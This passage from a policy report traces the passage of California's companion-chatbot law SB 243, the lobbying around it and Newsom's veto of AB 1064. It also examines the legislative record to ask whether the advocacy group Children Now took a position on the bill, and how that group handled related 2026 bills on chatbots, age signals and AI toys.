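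The case for removing the audits and the AI notices for all users was mainly about cost and burden, not free speech. Staff expected the notices to survive a First Amendment challenge because, under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can generally require businesses to disclose accurate, uncontroversial facts. Neither staff nor the EFF, in the objections that the analyses quote, raised a constitutional concern about the audits.

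The final Senate analysis still listed the EFF as opposed, but it quoted the group's objection to reward limits that were no longer in the bill. The quoted letter was plainly about an earlier version, though the EFF's other objections would still apply to the final text.

### Industry's change of position

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, testified against SB 243 on 8 July. CCIA (2025) argued that the bill would cover tutoring and mock-interview tools, require repeated pop-up notices and costly audits, and let people sue over a slightly late notification. It wanted the attorney general to enforce the law instead. Its spokesman, Aodhan Downey, also objected to age verification, which the July text didn't require.

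The September amendments met the objections to audits and to most of the notices, and exempted some low-risk tools. Industry had also wanted general assistants excluded and the right to sue replaced, but the amendments did neither. Downey nevertheless said on 9 September, in CCIA's *California Wraps Up Legislative Session With AI, Chatbot Measures Under Consideration* (2025), that SB 243 would provide "a safer environment for children" without "an overbroad ban on AI products". The statement also described the bill as banning addictive reward structures, although Padilla had deleted that provision five days earlier.

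*New California law forces chatbots to protect kids’ mental health* (Lecher, 2025) reported that CCIA ended up supporting the bill, but the final Senate analysis listed the group as an opponent as of 10 September. CCIA probably changed its public position without updating its position on the legislative record. Its statements read more like acceptance than endorsement, and in them CCIA always compared SB 243 favourably with AB 1064, the stricter bill it was trying to stop.

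Other industry groups were divided. The head of the Chamber of Progress, which Google, Apple and Amazon help fund, called SB 243 "practical, targeted, and workable". TechNet still had concerns about SB 243 but said its rules were clearer than those in AB 1064. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups led by the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, asked Newsom to veto both bills and warned that SB 243 would invite "speculative lawsuits" that small companies couldn't afford.

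Lima-Strong found that in the first half of 2025, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying. CCIA reported $60,000, Common Sense Media more than $94,000 and Tech Oversight California $1,500. These sums covered many bills and predated the September amendments, so they are only a rough guide to the pressure on SB 243, and it is impossible to tell from them what any group's money achieved.

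### One signature and one veto

SB 243 lets companies offer companion chatbots to minors if they take certain precautions. AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred them from doing so unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of specified harms. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) lists these harms, which included encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, offering unsupervised therapy, engaging in erotic interactions, and putting validation of a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety. From 2027, operators would have had to apply these limits to everyone they hadn't reasonably determined to be an adult.

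Groups that had withdrawn their support for SB 243 campaigned for Bauer-Kahan's bill. By 22 September nearly 70 organisations were asking Newsom to sign it, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025), which called it the only one of the two that "actually protects children". Padilla and Bauer-Kahan had each supported the other's bill, and both said Newsom could sign the two.

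On 13 October Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. He said in the signing announcement that technology without "real guardrails" could exploit and endanger children, and that California could lead in AI while protecting them. In his veto message he called the interactions that AB 1064 targeted "abhorrent", but wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. He argued that teenagers needed to learn to use AI safely.

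Newsom's worry was reasonable for some parts of the bill. No developer can promise that a language model will never flatter a child, and a coalition led by CCIA pointed out that a seven-year-old who asks about Santa Claus may deserve an answer that isn't strictly accurate. His worry was less convincing for erotic role-play, which a company can define and test for much more easily, and a narrower bill could have kept the ban on it.

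In his veto message, Newsom also cited SB 243 as a law that already dealt with these dangers. That fits the critics' fear that a weak bill would displace a strong one, but it doesn't prove that this happened, because Newsom also objected to the content of AB 1064 and might have vetoed it anyway.

Supporters of SB 243 mostly welcomed it as a beginning. Senator Steve Padilla had told the Senate that its safeguards would become "the bedrock for further regulation". In *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Padilla's office, Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition called it "an important first step", and Garcia thanked legislators for acting quickly.

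Steyer called the veto of AB 1064 "deeply disappointing" and blamed pressure from large technology companies in Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025). He said his group would start strengthening the bill that autumn and try to get it through the legislature in 2026. Newsom had also promised in his veto message to work on a new bill in 2026, using SB 243 as the framework.

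## What the record shows about Children Now's position

Nothing found so far in the legislative record shows Children Now taking a position on SB 243. The group isn't among the supporters that staff listed in April, July or September 2025, and nobody spoke for it on the bill at three of the four policy committee hearings. It may still have taken a position, because the lists leave out some groups that spoke. But these findings don't justify calling Children Now a supporter or a critic of the bill, or counting it among the groups that withdrew.

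### Four ways to back a bill

Sponsoring a bill is the strongest commitment a group can make to it, and staff name the sponsor as the bill's source in their analyses. People in Sacramento also use the word "sponsor" loosely. On 30 April, according to CalMatters' transcript, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told the Senate Health Committee that the group was "a proud sponsor of SB 243", but staff still listed Padilla as the only source in September. Common Sense Media had contributed a main witness at two hearings, but that doesn't make a group the sponsor.

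A group can instead write a letter of support. The letter applies to the version of the bill the group was responding to, but staff may keep quoting it after the text changes.

At the Assembly privacy committee's hearing on 8 July, each side could have two main witnesses, who got two minutes each. Other supporters could give only their name, organisation and position, a statement of a few seconds that legislators call a "me too". A me too shows which side of the bill a group is on, but not which provisions it cares about or how hard it is working for them.

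Praise for a law after it passes is the weakest evidence of the four. A group that welcomes a new law may have done nothing to help pass it, or may have opposed an earlier version. CCIA, a technology trade group, publicly spoke well of SB 243 while the Senate still listed the group as an opponent.

### Why the printed lists aren't enough

Staff compile their lists from written positions, so a group that only speaks may not appear. For example, representatives of the Children's Advocacy Institute, at the University of San Diego's law school, spoke for SB 243 at three hearings, but the institute is not on the April, July or September lists. Readers could confuse the institute with Children Now because their names are similar. A letter can also arrive too late to be included. On 8 July, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's representative apologised because the group hadn't sent its letter early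 enough for the committee's analysis.

CalMatters' Digital Democracy database is a better place to look because it combines letters to committees with what people said at hearings. Its Children Now profile lists 115 positions on bills and 165 appearances by the group's lobbyists. The appearance entries are more useful because each gives the date, speaker, bill and committee, and links to the testimony.

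The database lists only a group's last recorded position, without the date or the version of the bill. A "Support" entry for SB 243 wouldn't show whether Children Now had backed the strict July text or the narrower September one. The label also doesn't show how involved a group was. Children Now sponsored SB 867, a 2026 bill on toys, and the database lists its position as "Support".

The database's staff must also decide which names belong to the same organisation. They have linked nine variants to Children Now, including "ChildrenNow" and "Children Now (co-source)". If they missed a variant, any position recorded under it wouldn't show up in the profile.

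### What the hearings contain

| Hearing in 2025 | Who spoke for SB 243 | Children Now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Senate Judiciary, 8 April | Megan Garcia, Common Sense Media, Children's Advocacy Institute, California State Association of Psychiatrists | Did not speak on the bill |
| Senate Health, 30 April | Common Sense Media, Children's Advocacy Institute | Did not speak on the bill |
| Assembly Privacy, 8 July | Megan Garcia, California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, Children's Advocacy Institute | Did not speak on the bill |

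CalMatters' transcript of the April judiciary hearing also includes the bill's opponents, and Children Now wasn't among them. It wasn't among the opponents at the other two hearings either.

The July hearing is the most interesting because Children Now was there. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) shows Nora Angeles speaking for the group in support of SB 81, a bill to limit immigration enforcement in hospitals and clinics. The committee took up SB 243 later that afternoon, and no one from Children Now came forward. Stating support would have taken little effort if Angeles was still in the room and the group had a position. The group's silence makes it a little less likely that Children Now actively supported the bill in early July, but this is weak evidence because advocates often leave once their own bill is done, and the committee had to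 wait for Padilla to arrive.

The Assembly Judiciary Committee heard SB 243 a week later, on 15 July. A spoken position from Children Now could appear in the transcript of that hearing (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary*, 2025) or in the database's 2025 entries for the group. Anyone who needs a definite answer can check both or ask Children Now.

### After the September amendments

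The September amendments came too late for any committee to take testimony on the final text, so any brief statement of position Children Now made at a 2025 hearing would concern an earlier and stricter bill. A group that wanted to respond to the amendments had to write a letter or make a public statement.

The September floor analyses, which CalMatters reproduces on its page for the bill, contain no such response from Children Now. The group published its review of 2025 on 5 December, almost two months after Newsom signed SB 243. The review covered children's mental health online at some length but didn't mention the law. Because the review was mostly about the group's own victories, the omission suggests that Children Now didn't regard SB 243 as one of its achievements, but it doesn't show what the group thought of the law.

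The lists in the September analyses can also mislead. Assembly staff updated their analysis of the amended bill to include Tech Oversight California's letter of withdrawal. They kept a supporting quotation from the Transparency Coalition but cut the paragraph giving the coalition's reasons. The final Senate list omits the coalition, although its founders later urged Newsom to sign the bill "speedily" in a release from Senator Steve Padilla's office.

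So a missing name doesn't necessarily mean that a group withdrew its support, and because the Senate analysis includes outdated letters, a quoted letter may not reflect the group's view of the final text. Children Now's absence is even more ambiguous, because it wasn't on the earlier lists and had no listed support to withdraw.

### The Digital Age Assurance Act

Children Now's main effort on online safety in 2025 was the Wicks bill it sponsored, the Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043). It coordinated the campaign of more than 380 organisations and arranged a newspaper opinion piece by a student mental health advocate. Newsom signed AB 1043 on the same day as SB 243.

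The act creates a way for a device to tell an app roughly how old its user is. Under the text Newsom signed, this works as follows:

1. When an adult sets up a device for a child, the operating system asks for the child's age or birth date.
2. The operating system turns the answer into one of four age ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. When the child downloads and opens an app, the app's developer must request a signal with that range.
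4. The developer then has actual knowledge of the range.

The last step matters for SB 243's duties to known minors. Suppose a father enters his 13-year-old daughter's real birth date when he sets up her phone, and she installs a companion app without telling it her age. The app's operator could say it didn't know she was a child, but a signal would make that very hard to argue. SB 243's AI disclosure, break reminders and measures against sexual content should then all apply.

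The age signal has limits. Nobody has to verify the birth date, and a child who borrows a parent's phone will look like an adult. The act partly deals with this by requiring a developer that has clear and convincing evidence of a different age to rely on its own information. A single chat about eighth-grade homework might not meet that standard. The act is also built around apps, so a companion that people reach only through a web browser may never receive a signal.

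The timing is a bigger problem. AB 1043 takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties to known minors. On that schedule, AB 1043's signals will never trigger those duties. They will probably be more useful under the age rules in Adam's Law.

There is no evidence that Children Now designed AB 1043 to fill the gap in SB 243, although the two laws complement each other. AB 1043 applies to apps in general, and Children Now's review of 2025 discussed it without mentioning chatbots.

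### Chatbots in 2026

The record is much fuller for 2026. That February, Lishaun Francis, Children Now's behavioral health director, signed a critique of a ballot measure on children's AI safety backed by OpenAI and Common Sense Media, another large children's group. But all three organisations supported the year's main chatbot bill, SB 1119.

Children Now's clearest documented position is on SB 1119, the Padilla bill that became Adam's Law. Nichole Rocha appeared for Children Now when the Assembly privacy committee heard the bill on 1 July 2026, and Digital Democracy lists the group's position as support. Children Now didn't sponsor the bill.

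The bill moved through the legislature alongside AB 2023, by Wicks and Bauer-Kahan. In April the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026) said both bills would restrict advertising to children and the sale, sharing and use of children's private information. They would also set up public reporting of incidents, have the attorney general develop auditing standards and let families sue. Common Sense Media's *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023* (2026) adds that both bills required a crisis response when a child signals self-harm and targeted the design features that keep children hooked.

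Several of these terms, particularly the audits and the limits on engagement, resemble provisions removed from SB 243 in September 2025. The Assembly passed AB 2023 on 27 May and sent it to the Senate. Newsom signed SB 1119 in September.

Children Now went further on AI toys by sponsoring SB 867, a bill by Padilla that would suspend their sale for four years while the state works out how to regulate them. *Powering Policy Change*, the group's list of sponsored bills for 2026, argues that these toys have exposed children to harmful material "while posing as safe products".

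SB 867 is much stricter than SB 243, and there is a reasonable case for stricter rules for toys. A talking bear that remembers a child from day to day could well meet SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, and a company that sells it for five-year-olds would struggle to deny knowing that its users are minors. But SB 243's protections would do little for children that young. A five-year-old can't use a crisis text line, and a reminder that the bear isn't human is irrelevant. The argument against SB 867 is that a ban on sales would also stop harmless toys, and that four years is a very long time in this industry.

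### What these choices suggest

Children Now generally wants companies, rather than parents, to be responsible for keeping children safe online. It says so directly about another of its 2026 bills, a Wicks proposal that would require protective default settings on online services that children are likely to use. AB 1043 is a partial exception because it depends on a parent entering the right birth date. The group also seems to favour stricter rules for younger children, though one toy bill is weak evidence for this.

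Children Now sponsored or co-sponsored 12 bills in 2026, and only SB 867 was specifically about AI. The others included bills on diaper ingredients, infant formula, teacher apprenticeships and housing for young people. A group with that many commitments may not have taken up SB 243 in 2025. This is probably the most likely explanation for its absence, though there is no direct evidence for it.

Children Now's support for SB 1119, the stronger bill, doesn't show what position it held on SB 243. A group would have supported SB 1119 whether it had welcomed SB 243 as a first step, thought it too weak, or not considered chatbots until 2026.

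Children Now's alliances don't indicate its position on SB 243 either, because it has worked with both sides of the 2025 dispute. It sponsored Padilla's toy bill and co-sponsored his bill on college grants. It also co-sponsored the Wicks bill on default settings with Tech Oversight California, which had withdrawn its support for SB 243.
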